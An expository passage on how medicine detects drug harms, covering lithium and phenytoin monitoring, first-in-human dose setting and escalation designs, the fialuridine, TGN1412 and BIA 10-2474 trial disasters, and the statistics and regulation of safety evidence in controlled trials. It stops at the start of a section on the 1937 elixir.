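Suppose a patient takes 900 mg of lithium carbonate a day, which contains about 24.4 mmol of lithium, and has a lithium clearance of 36 litres a day. The average concentration is 24.4 ÷ 36, or about 0.68 mmol/L. The patient then starts another drug that cuts the clearance by 40%, to 21.6 litres a day. The average rises to 24.4 ÷ 21.6, or about 1.13 mmol/L, although the lithium dose hasn't changed. To bring the average back to 0.68, the doctor would have to reduce the dose to 540 mg a day.

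Several common medicines can raise the level of lithium in the blood by slowing its removal from the body. NICE's *Bipolar, schizophrenia and other psychoses* names non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, a group that includes ibuprofen, and thiazide diuretics, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure. The level can also rise when a patient develops another illness or their kidneys begin to fail.

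The lithium level rises gradually. If the patient's body used to clear half the lithium in 24 hours, it now takes 40, and the average level reaches about 1.0 after three days. A patient who had a normal result the week before might not be due for another test for nearly three months. The schedule therefore works only if whoever prescribes the second drug knows about the lithium and orders an extra test.

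The clinic's 12-hour level is a single reading and differs from the average in this calculation. In someone who takes lithium twice a day, the sample comes just before the next dose, when the level is lowest. GPnotebook therefore gives a 12-hour range of 0.4 to 0.8 for people who take it twice a day and 0.7 to 1.0 for those who take it once. A doctor needs to know how often the patient takes lithium before judging the result.

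A doctor can do this calculation without settling whether lithium works through inositol or GSK-3, but does need to know that the kidneys remove almost all of the lithium from the body. A doctor who didn't know this would have no reason to worry about ibuprofen, which can make the kidneys clear lithium more slowly.

### Warfarin, phenytoin and clozapine

Warfarin requires blood tests even though its mechanism is well understood. It prevents clots by blocking the recycling of vitamin K, which the liver needs to make several clotting proteins. The right dose still varies widely between people, and changes with diet and other medicines. Doctors usually measure how long the blood takes to clot rather than the level of warfarin in it, and for most patients they aim for about two to three times the normal time. This is in some ways a better test than a lithium level, because it measures the effect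 that can make a patient bleed. However, it takes a few days to reflect a change in dose, because the clotting proteins already in the blood have to run down first.

Phenytoin, a drug for epilepsy, is awkward for another reason. The liver enzymes that break it down can only work so fast, and at ordinary doses they are already near their limit. If the limit is V mg a day, and K is the concentration at which the enzymes work at half that speed, then a daily dose of R produces a steady concentration of

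C = K × R ÷ (V − R)

With V at 500 mg a day and K at 4 mg per litre, both fairly typical values, a dose of 300 mg a day gives a level of 6 mg per litre, below the usual range of 10 to 20. Raising the dose to 400 mg gives 16. Raising it by another eighth, to 450 mg, gives 36, enough to make many patients confused and unsteady on their feet. At 500 mg a day the level would never settle. With lithium, raising the dose by an eighth would raise the average level by only an eighth.

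Doctors prescribe clozapine, an antipsychotic, for schizophrenia that has not improved on other drugs, and they regularly count the patient's neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The drug can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of these cells that can lead to a fatal infection. Most cases occur in the first months, so US prescribing information recommends weekly counts for six months, fortnightly counts for the next six, and monthly counts after that.

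American regulators used to enforce these counts. A programme that began in 2015 (The Medical Letter, 2025) required doctors, pharmacies and patients to enrol, and pharmacies needed a blood result before they dispensed clozapine. The FDA announced that from 24 February 2025 it no longer expected anyone to take part (*Information on Clozapine*, 2025), and it formally removed the programme with effect from 13 June (FDA, 2025).

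The FDA decided that the compulsory programme was no longer necessary, but it still recommends the counts and keeps neutropenia in the drug's boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label. A compulsory programme can do harm, since a patient whose blood test is late may go without a drug that reduces the risk of suicide, but more patients may go untested without the programme.

### What a blood test needs to work

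Each of these tests measures something that usually changes before the patient is seriously harmed, but none covers every danger. Clozapine, for example, can also inflame the heart and block the bowel, and a neutrophil count detects neither. A test can be unreliable even for the harm it is meant to track. Noack and Trautner's patient seemed well at a lithium level of 2.1 mmol/L, and a patient with tremor and confusion may be poisoned at a level that looks acceptable.

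The doctor also has to get the result before the harm is done, and then have some way of reversing the process.

| Drug | What doctors measure | Main harm they are trying to prevent | What they can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | Concentration in the blood | Poisoning, especially of the brain | Reduce or stop the drug; dialysis in severe cases |
| Warfarin | Clotting time | Bleeding | Miss doses; give vitamin K or clotting proteins |
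| Phenytoin | Concentration in the blood | Confusion and loss of balance | Reduce or stop the drug, and wait while the level slowly falls |
| Clozapine | Neutrophil count | Fatal infection | Stop the drug; the count usually recovers |

Stopping these drugs can also be dangerous. Patients who stop warfarin may develop a clot, and those who stop phenytoin may have seizures. WB became manic whenever he came off lithium, so Cade restarted it, and the drug killed him.

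Many patients do not get the tests they should. ELFT's *Protocol for the Safe Use of Lithium* (2024), written for staff at an NHS trust in east London, reports that local and national audits have found lithium monitoring inadequate. Each test requires the patient to turn up 12 hours after a dose, the laboratory to report the result, and someone to act on it. A patient who misses one of the three-monthly tests goes six months without a check on their lithium level.

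Even fully following NICE's guideline may not protect older people, whose kidneys tend to remove lithium more slowly. *The importance of safe lithium plasma monitoring in older people* (2025) argues that the guideline is not specific enough to keep them safe.

Lithium can also damage the kidneys over many years in people whose levels stay within the permitted range, and the lithium test may not reveal the damage. Suppose the clearance of the patient on 900 mg a day falls slowly from 36 litres to 24. Each time the level rises slightly, the doctor lowers the dose a little, until the patient is taking 600 mg. The average level is still 0.68, so every lithium result since the first could have been normal while clearance fell by a third.

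Doctors test the kidneys separately for this reason, but kidney function also declines with age and other illnesses, so doctors may struggle to tell how much of the loss lithium caused. If the patient stops taking lithium, the kidneys may not recover and the mania may return.

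## Finding a safe dose in the first human trials

Doctors learned how much lithium is too much partly from patients it poisoned. Researchers testing a new drug in people for the first time have no such experience, so they base the first dose on laboratory and animal experiments. They then raise the dose in steps, watching for harm. The volunteers are usually healthy, but researchers test drugs they expect to be toxic, such as many cancer drugs, in patients instead.

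### The first dose

The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) sets out the usual calculation for healthy volunteers. Toxicologists give several species a range of doses and find the highest dose for each species that does not significantly increase harmful effects compared with a control group.

They then convert this dose into a human equivalent. Small animals usually tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than people do, so the FDA compares species by body surface area. Researchers divide the dose per kilogram by 12.3 for a mouse, 6.2 for a rat, 3.1 for a macaque or 1.8 for a dog. They take the lowest result, unless another species is clearly a better guide to how people will respond, and divide it by a safety factor, normally 10.

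Suppose the highest harmless dose is 50 mg per kg in rats and 9 mg per kg in dogs. The human equivalents are 8.1 and 5.0 mg per kg. Dividing the lower figure by 10 gives 0.5 mg per kg, or 30 mg for a 60 kg person.

The FDA calls the factor of 10 a historically accepted value, and nobody derived it from a theory. It is meant to allow for people being more sensitive than the animals and for harms that animals can't report, such as headaches. Researchers should use a larger factor if the harm in animals was severe or irreversible, came without warning, or rose steeply with dose, or if nobody has yet tried a drug with the same target in people. They have to use their judgement to decide how much larger.

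None of this requires knowing how the drug works, which is a weakness when a drug acts strongly on people at doses that do little to animals. The alternative is to start from the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the smallest dose expected to have any biological effect in a person. Researchers estimate it partly from experiments on human cells. For a drug that binds to a receptor, a simple estimate is

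share of receptors occupied = C ÷ (C + K)

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of the receptors. If the researchers want to start at 10% occupancy, they choose a dose that makes C one-ninth of K.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) lets companies base the starting dose on either method, depending on how uncertain they are about the drug. In healthy volunteers, the first dose should normally be too low to have the intended effect.

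### The 3+3 design

In cancer trials, researchers usually look for the maximum tolerated dose, because they expect a higher dose to work better and will accept serious side effects. Before the trial, they define the dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects severe enough to stop them raising the dose. According to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, the target is usually the dose at which 20–33% of patients have a dose-limiting toxicity.

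The most common method in cancer trials is the 3+3 design. In its usual form, it works like this:

1. Three patients take the first dose, and the doctors observe them for a fixed period, often three or four weeks.
2. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients take the next dose up.
3. If one has a dose-limiting toxicity, three more patients take the same dose. The doctors raise the dose only if none of these three has one.
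4. If two or more patients at the same dose have a dose-limiting toxicity, the doctors stop raising it. The dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose, often after more patients have taken it.

Let p be the true chance that a patient has a dose-limiting toxicity at some dose. The trial moves past that dose if all three patients escape, or if exactly one of the first three is affected and the next three escape. The chance of this is

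(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The chance that a trial moves to a higher dose is about 91% when the current dose seriously harms 10% of patients, 49% when it harms 30%, and 17% when it harms half. The design can therefore go past a dose that is already too harmful, and it can also stop too early. If each of the first three doses seriously harms 10% of patients, a quarter of trials will never reach the fourth.

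These errors are unavoidable with so few patients. Even at a dose that harms 63% of people, a group of three patients will all be unharmed one time in twenty. A harm that affects one person in a thousand will almost certainly not appear, and finding it takes far larger trials.

### The continual reassessment method

The 3+3 design bases each decision only on patients at the current dose. The continual reassessment method, which statisticians introduced in 1990, uses every result so far. Before the trial, the researchers guess the toxicity rate at each dose. They then link the guesses with a curve that has one adjustable number, b. A common version is

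toxicity rate at a dose = (guessed rate at that dose)ᵇ

If b is 1, the researchers' guesses are right. If b is below 1, the drug is more toxic than they guessed at every dose, and if b is above 1, it is less toxic. The researchers start with a range of values for b and give each a weight. After each group of patients, they multiply each weight by the probability of the results if that value of b were true, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. They use the new weights to average the toxicity rates for each dose across the values of b. The next patients take the dose whose average rate is closest to the target.

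Suppose researchers guess that four doses have toxicity rates of 5%, 12%, 25% and 40%, and the target rate is 25%. They think b is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2. They start three patients on dose 2 to be cautious. The table shows the estimated toxicity rates before and after the results.

| | Before the trial | 0 of 3 patients affected | 1 of 3 affected | 2 of 3 affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
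| Dose 1 | 9.2% | 5.2% | 14.8% | 19.9% |
| Dose 2 | 16.0% | 10.0% | 24.6% | 31.4% |
| Dose 3 | 27.1% | 19.3% | 38.5% | 46.4% |
| Dose 4 | 39.7% | 31.4% | 52.2% | 59.9% |
| Next patients take | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 2 | Dose 1 |

The results from three patients on dose 2 have changed the estimate for dose 4, which nobody has taken. Estimating from the curve in this way saves patients if the curve is roughly the right shape, but can be misleading if it isn't.

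*Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) states that simulations have consistently favoured the newer designs over the 3+3. A later simulation of small trials, with three doses and at most 18 patients, did not favour them (Hinsley, 2019, *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*). The 3+3 found the right dose 46% of the time on average, while versions of continual reassessment found it 36% to 49% of the time. The success rate of continual reassessment also varied more, from 10% to 92% depending on the drug's true toxicity and the initial guesses, compared with 30% to 63% for the 3+3.

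James, Symeonides and colleagues applied both methods to the results of a real cancer trial in *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology* (2016). All versions found the right maximum tolerated dose, but the same team notes in *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models* (2021) that continual reassessment put fewer patients on doses that were too low or too toxic.

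Le Tourneau and colleagues reviewed 84 first trials of targeted cancer drugs and found that about half used the 3+3, while only 7% used a form of continual reassessment. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, suggest that designs like the 3+3 may survive only because they are easy to explain. That is a real advantage in a hospital, where doctors have to follow the rules, but some patients miss out on a useful dose under these designs.

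### Fialuridine, 1993

In 1993, American researchers began giving fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B, to 15 patients who were due to take it for six months. Peltz and Glenn report in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* that the patients took 0.1 or 0.25 mg per kg a day. For eight weeks the drug suppressed the virus and caused few side effects. By week 13 the researchers had stopped the trial. Seven patients had developed liver failure. Five of them died, and the other two survived with transplants.

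This was a phase II trial. According to *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells*, four earlier trials had found no toxicity. But patients in those trials took the drug for less time. *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* describes 67 patients who took it for two to four weeks without apparent liver damage. Within six months, three had died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis. Hepatitis B also destroys the liver, so it was not obvious that the drug had caused these deaths.

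*Evidence-based selection of training compounds* recounts that tests in mice, rats, dogs and primates had given no warning either. Fialuridine interferes with the copying of DNA in mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, so the damage builds up slowly. Peltz and Glenn cite evidence that human mitochondria have a protein that lets the drug in and that mouse mitochondria lack this protein. When they gave fialuridine to mice with human liver cells, the animals' livers failed.

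An FDA inquiry criticised the investigators for attributing warning signs to the patients' hepatitis, but an Institute of Medicine committee later found no negligence. The FDA now recommends that companies developing antiretroviral drugs, some of which are chemically similar to the one in the trial, check for mitochondrial damage before human trials.

### TGN1412, 2006

TeGenero, a German company, developed the antibody TGN1412 for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It activates T cells, a type of immune cell, through a receptor called CD28. Macaques had tolerated 50 mg per kg. By the FDA's method, that is equivalent to about 16 mg per kg in a person, and a safety factor of 10 would allow a starting dose of 1.6 mg per kg. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg per kg, which looked very cautious.

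On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in London received that dose. Within about 90 minutes they all had a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release a flood of inflammatory chemicals. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* reports that several organs stopped working properly in at least four of them. All six survived, some with permanent injuries. The doctors had infused the men about ten minutes apart, which left too little time to learn from the first man's reaction.

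The occupancy formula shows that the dose was far too high. At 0.1 mg per kg, the concentration in the blood would have been about ten times K, so the antibody would have occupied about 90% of its receptors. A dose a hundred times smaller, about 0.001 mg per kg, would have occupied 10%.

British regulators found nothing wrong with the batch of drug, according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*. Researchers first suspected that monkeys' CD28 differed slightly from the human version, but it turned out to be identical. A better explanation, proposed in 2010, is that TGN1412 also activates human effector memory T cells, which release inflammatory chemicals, whereas the same cells in macaques have no CD28 for it to bind to.

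The animal tests had given a faint warning. *TGN1412* notes that monkeys released low levels of these chemicals and that TeGenero had done too few experiments on human cells. An expert group chaired by Sir Gordon Duff investigated the trial and recommended, among other things, that researchers consider the MABEL and wait longer between volunteers. European regulators published a guideline for first human trials in 2007.

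### BIA 10-2474, 2016

The next disaster happened under that guideline in Rennes, where the French research company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474 for the Portuguese company Bial. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like chemicals, and Bial hoped it would relieve pain. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* reports that single doses of up to 100 mg had raised no concerns.

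In January 2016, six volunteers began taking 50 mg a day. The first man to fall ill went to hospital on the fifth day and later died. Biotrial gave the other five another dose the morning after he went to hospital. Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016), in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably*, report serious adverse events in all six volunteers.

*Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports that high doses of BIA 10-2474 killed some animals and made others weak and unsteady. These animal tests did not predict the severe brain damage it caused in people at 50 mg a day. Hundreds of people had taken other drugs that block FAAH, BIA 10-2474's intended target, without similar harm. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that the FDA and EMA investigated for about 18 months and concluded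 that blocking FAAH was not the cause. The drug had harmed the volunteers by acting on something else, so knowing its intended target would not have protected them.

French inspectors faulted Biotrial for continuing the trial after the first man went to hospital, and both companies for alerting the authorities late. A French expert committee also found that much smaller doses blocked the enzyme almost completely, so there was little to gain from 50 mg.

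The trial prompted EMA to revise its guideline, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017). The new version, in force since February 2018, addresses several of these failings:

- In every group, one volunteer should normally take the drug first, sometimes alongside one on placebo. The doctors observe them before treating the rest.
- Before raising the dose, the researchers review the results from all earlier groups, including any harm that appeared late.
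- They set a maximum exposure in advance, taking into account the point at which a higher dose would have no further effect on the target.
- They stop dosing at once if one healthy volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused.

Under the last rule, the other volunteers in Rennes would not have received their sixth dose, though they might still have been injured. Staggered dosing would have helped only if Biotrial had watched the first volunteer for at least five days.

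### Replacing animal tests

Fialuridine and TGN1412 both seemed safe in animals, which is one argument for testing drugs on human cells instead. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to reduce animal testing, starting with monoclonal antibodies, the class that includes TGN1412. Its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* extends the plan to other drugs later. The agency wants animal tests to become the exception by 2030, and possibly by 2028, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA celebrates progress to end animal testing* (2026).

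The FDA has since issued draft guidance that would let companies shorten or skip six-month primate studies for some antibodies. Testing one antibody can take more than 100 primates at about $50,000 each, or over $5 million. On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a rule replacing references to "animal" tests with "nonclinical" tests throughout its drug regulations. The rule does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. It takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless the FDA receives significant objections and withdraws it (National Law Review, *Beyond Animal Testing*, 2026).

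The FDA points out that more than 90% of drugs that pass animal tests never reach the market. Many of them fail for lack of benefit, so the figure is weaker evidence against animal tests than it seems. In Technology Networks' *Experts Urge Caution as FDA Moves Away From Animal Testing*, the law professor Sara Gerke objects that nobody has shown the new methods to be at least as good as animal tests. TGN1412 supports her caution. In later experiments, human cells barely reacted to the antibody when it was dissolved in the liquid around them, but reacted strongly when researchers fixed it to a surface. A standard test on human cells could therefore also have missed the danger.

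### What raising the dose step by step assumes

Disasters like these are rare. Over about fifty years, researchers worldwide reported twelve deaths in phase I trials, five of them possibly due to the drug. Starting with a low dose and raising it slowly works for most drugs because the harm usually grows with the dose, appears soon after it, and affects only the person who took it.

The first assumption is mostly sound, but harm can grow abruptly. A small increase in phenytoin can push its level in the blood far above the safe range. BIA 10-2474 seemed harmless in single doses of 100 mg, but 50 mg became dangerous when volunteers took it every day. An allergic reaction may depend more on the patient than on the dose, so working up from a low dose may not reveal it.

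Delayed harm is harder to deal with. Suppose a drug causes liver failure nine weeks after the first dose, and each week the researchers give a higher dose to a new group of eight. By the time anyone in the first group falls ill, 72 people have taken the drug, most of them at higher doses. Waiting nine weeks between groups would avoid this, but nobody knows before the trial how long to wait.

The third assumption holds for almost every drug, and it would also matter for the gradual release of AI models. TGN1412 injured only the six men who took it, because they could not pass the reaction on to anyone else. Live vaccines are an exception. The weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine can spread from a vaccinated child to other people, so it may keep spreading after vaccination stops, and in rare cases it can regain the ability to paralyse.

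## What a controlled trial can and cannot show about safety

The doctors who gave fialuridine to hepatitis patients blamed early signs of liver damage on the hepatitis. They had no similar patients off the drug for comparison. A randomised controlled trial provides that comparison, usually with hundreds or thousands of patients. It can show that a drug causes harm before anyone knows how, but it can't rule out harm that is rare or appears late.

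### Random allocation and blinding

If doctors could choose who gets a new drug, they might give it to their sickest patients, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. Researchers can correct for differences they know about, such as age, but not for those nobody has thought of. In a randomised trial, a computer assigns each patient to a group by chance. The groups then differ only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how big a difference luck is likely to produce.

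In the modafinil trials in children, 13 of 1,585 on the drug stopped taking it because of a rash, compared with none of 380 on placebo. Suppose, for simplicity, that all these children were in one randomised trial and that modafinil had nothing to do with the rashes. The same 13 children would then have had a rash in either group, and each had about an 81% chance of being assigned to the modafinil group. The chance that all 13 were is about 6%, which can be calculated without knowing how modafinil works or how it might cause a rash. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

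FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) repeats the agency's rule that a trial must distinguish a drug's effect from "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation". The control group accounts for spontaneous change because the disease also changes in patients on placebo.

In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug. Patients who expect side effects tend to notice more of them, and a doctor who knows that a patient is on the new drug may look harder for a rash, or explain it away. Blinding makes such errors about equally common in both groups. It fails if the drug has an obvious effect that reveals who is taking it. Randomisation can also fail if many patients drop out and those who leave one group differ from those who leave the other.

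### Stopping a trial early

Blinded doctors can't tell whether one group is dying faster than the other, so many large trials have a data monitoring committee of independent doctors and statisticians who review the results by group at set intervals. The company and the investigators stay blinded. The committee can recommend continuing the trial, changing it (for example, by dropping the highest dose) or stopping it.

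In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, in about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. That December the committee monitoring the trial reported 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the statin-only group, and Pfizer stopped the trial at once. If the drug had made no difference, a gap this large would have occurred only about one time in a hundred. The committee could act on the difference in deaths without knowing why the patients had died, as another committee had done in 1989 in CAST, a trial of heart-rhythm drugs.

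Checking a trial's data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a committee checks a harmless drug five times, using the usual 5% threshold each time, that chance is about 14%. Committees therefore usually demand stronger evidence at early checks, though they tend to accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

### The rule of three

Suppose a drug harms a fraction p of patients, and n patients take it. If the patients are independent of one another, the chance that none of them is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still fits the result, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

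(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how common a reaction could be when a trial finds no cases of it. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Researchers would need about 30,000 patients without a case to lower that limit to 1 in 10,000.

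A drug that causes no cases of a reaction in trials may still cause many once it is widely used. None of the more than 3,500 patients in the modafinil trials developed angioedema, which puts the upper bound on the true rate at about 1 in 1,170. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but if a million people then took the drug, more than 850 could have this reaction without contradicting the trials.

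### When the harm also happens without the drug

The rule of three works for harms so rare without the drug that a single case would alert doctors. Heart attacks are too common for that. Suppose 1% of patients would have one during the trial anyway, and the drug causes one more per 1,000 patients. With 3,000 patients in each group, researchers should expect about 30 heart attacks on placebo and 33 on the drug, and chance alone often produces a bigger difference.

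If a is the rate without the drug and b the rate with it, a standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (b − a)²

This gives the trial an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The table shows the total number of patients needed across both groups when the drug causes one extra case per 1,000 patients. The top row instead uses the rule of three to give the number of patients who must take the drug for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

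| Patients who would have the harm anyway | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 47,000 |
| 1% | 326,000 |
| 5% | 1.5 million |

A trial can detect a large relative increase in risk much more easily than a small one. If a drug doubled the rate of heart attacks from 1% to 2%, a trial of about 4,600 patients would be enough to detect the increase. Trials have difficulty detecting when a drug makes a common illness slightly more common. One extra heart attack per 1,000 patients would mean 10,000 extra heart attacks among ten million users, which is why the painkiller rofecoxib could do so much damage.

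### How many people take a drug before approval

Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted the people who had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. Their counts include healthy volunteers and anyone who took even one dose. The right-hand column applies the rule of three to their figures.

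| Type of medicine | Median number of people | Upper bound on a harm that nobody had |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 9,772 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Non-orphan medicines for long-term use | 2,253 | 1 in 750 |
| All non-orphan medicines | 1,787 | 1 in 600 |
| Cancer medicines | 588 | 1 in 200 |
| Orphan medicines (for rare diseases) | 333 | 1 in 110 |

The median number of patients studied before approval, across all new medicines, fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017. Bouwman and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the growing share of medicines for rare diseases and narrowly defined patient groups. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) reports a median of 1,708 for non-orphan medicines in 2000–2010, and that figure has changed little since.

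Far fewer people take a drug for long in trials. An international guideline from 1994 recommends that drugs for long-term use against diseases that don't threaten life be given to at least 1,000 people, 300 of them for six months and 100 for a year. The guideline gives no reason for these numbers. By the rule of three, treating 100 people for a year can rule out only harms that affect more than about 3% of patients within that year.

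Bouwman and colleagues report that 46% of non-orphan medicines for long-term use fell short of the recommendation to treat at least 300 people for six months, up from 20% in the previous decade. The true share is probably lower than 46%, because 57 of the 71 medicines counted as falling short had no usable figure in the public assessment reports. Only 14 are known to have had fewer than 300 people treated for six months.

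### Harm that trials miss for other reasons

A trial can have enough patients and still end too soon to detect a harm. Ingenol mebutate was a gel for actinic keratosis, rough patches of sun-damaged skin that can turn cancerous. About 1,165 people had used it before its approval in 2012, none for more than three days. That was the intended treatment, but a cancer takes much longer to appear. The manufacturer withdrew the gel in 2020, after studies linked it to more skin cancer.

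Researchers also exclude patients who seem likely to come to harm. In a trial published in 1999, spironolactone cut deaths by 30% among people with severe heart failure. The drug can raise potassium in the blood enough to stop the heart, so the researchers excluded people with poor kidney function and tested everyone else's potassium regularly. Doctors in Ontario then began prescribing spironolactone far more widely. Among older patients there who had recently been hospitalized for heart failure and were taking a standard class of heart drugs, hospital admissions for high potassium rose from 2.4 per 1,000 in 1994 to 11.0 in 2001. Deaths linked to high potassium rose from 0.3 to 2.0 per 1,000.

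Nobody can test every combination of drugs, since 1,000 drugs make 499,500 possible pairs. Roche's blood pressure drug mibefradil went on sale in the US in 1997. It blocks a liver enzyme that clears many other medicines, so their levels in the body can climb. Roche withdrew it a year later, when the list of drugs unsafe to take with it had passed 25.

A trial can miss some harms because nobody asks about them. In a Spanish study from 1997, doctors followed 344 patients who had started taking common antidepressants and had no sexual problems beforehand. When the doctors asked, 58% reported such problems, but 14% mentioned them unprompted. The study had no placebo group, so depression may have caused some of these problems, but the difference between the two figures comes from whether the doctors asked. A trial in which doctors waited for complaints could have missed most of the cases.

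Companies may also leave harm out of what they publish. In 2010, German reviewers obtained unpublished data on reboxetine, an antidepressant that Pfizer sold in Europe. Pfizer had not published the results for almost three-quarters of the patients in the trials. The published trials made the drug look useful, but with all the trials included it did no better than placebo and had more side effects. US law now requires sponsors to post many trial results within a year, but *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that sponsors took longer than that on average for drugs approved from 2016 to 2024.

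### From the trial to the next patient

A trial's result is externally valid if it also holds for people outside the trial. If researchers drew their volunteers at random from everyone who would later take the drug, statistics alone would justify extending the result to those people. Researchers almost never do this, because volunteers come from the hospitals that take part and have to meet the entry criteria. Assigning these volunteers to groups at random doesn't make them typical of the people who will later take the drug.

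Doctors often apply a trial's result to individual patients by assuming that the drug changes a risk by the same proportion in everyone. Suppose a drug halves the risk of stroke in a trial and causes serious bleeding in 1% of patients. Among 100 people with a 10% risk of stroke, it would prevent five strokes and cause one serious bleed. Among 200 people with a 1% risk, it would prevent one stroke and cause two serious bleeds. The assumption is often reasonable, but the trial has not shown that it holds for any particular patient.

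The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that a good trial proves only that a drug worked for the people in it. To conclude that it will work for someone else, a doctor also needs to know that the drug can act in the same way in that person, and that the other conditions it needs, which Cartwright calls support factors, are present. The trial can't provide this knowledge, because its result is an average over people who may respond very differently. A drug that helps most patients and kills a few can still do well on average.

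Spironolactone illustrates her point. Prescriptions also rose steeply in a region of Scotland after the 1999 trial, but hospital admissions for high potassium did not, probably because doctors there tested patients' blood more carefully. Such testing was one of the conditions that made the drug safe in the trial.

Doctors could answer that human bodies are similar enough for most trial results to apply to other patients, and that they can look for exceptions by enrolling a wider range of patients and comparing subgroups. This is sensible, but it doesn't refute Cartwright, because doctors know from outside the trial that bodies are similar. They may not need to know much, though. A doctor who knows that failing kidneys retain potassium can avoid the worst danger of spironolactone without knowing exactly how the drug helps the heart.

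### One trial instead of two

The FDA traditionally expected two trials showing that a drug works. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one would now normally be enough, if other evidence supports it. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, but both have since left those posts (BioSpace, *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*).

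The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs is a smaller change than it sounds. The law has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had only one pivotal trial. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy.

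Prasad and Makary concede that a second trial is very effective at screening out useless drugs. By their figures, an inert substance has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. They argue that this screening matters less now because scientists understand drugs better before the trial.

How much a second trial matters depends on what share of the drugs that companies test work. Suppose a working drug has a 90% chance of passing each trial. If half of the drugs work, only 2.7% of those that pass one trial are useless. If one in ten works, 20% are useless, and a second trial would cut that to 0.7%.

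This makes a drug with an unknown mechanism a poor candidate for the new policy. Prasad and Makary say the FDA may still require more trials if a drug's mechanism is "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific". The FDA adds in its June 2026 draft guidance that the usual statistical threshold may be too lenient for a single trial when scientists don't understand the disease and the drug well. The guidance is still a draft, and the agency took comments until 22 September, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

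A second trial also adds patients in whom harm can appear. If a company drops one of two trials that would each have put 1,500 people on the drug, the upper bound on the rate of a harm that no patient in the trials had doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The FDA acknowledges in the draft that a trial large enough to prove a benefit may be too small or too short to establish safety, and that it may then ask for a larger, longer or additional one. Prasad and Makary also promise more data collection after approval, but any harm that appears then will be in ordinary users of the drug.

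The FDA is also trying out real-time trials, in which its reviewers see results while a trial is still running. In April, the agency announced two such cancer trials and plans for a wider pilot (Tobolowsky and Valentine, *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, 2026). It intended to choose the pilot's participants in August (FDA, 2026). *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs*, which Hogan Lovells Cadwalader published in October 2026, mentions the pilot but no participants.

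Reviewers who see the data as it comes in could notice a common harm sooner. Because they would check more often, they would need strict thresholds to avoid false alarms, as monitoring committees do. Seeing the data earlier would not help them detect a harm that is too rare or too slow to appear in the trial.

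## Thalidomide and the duty to prove safety before sale

Until 1938, American companies could sell a new drug without testing it. Congress changed the law after a medicine for infections such as sore throats killed more than 100 people.

### The elixir of 1937

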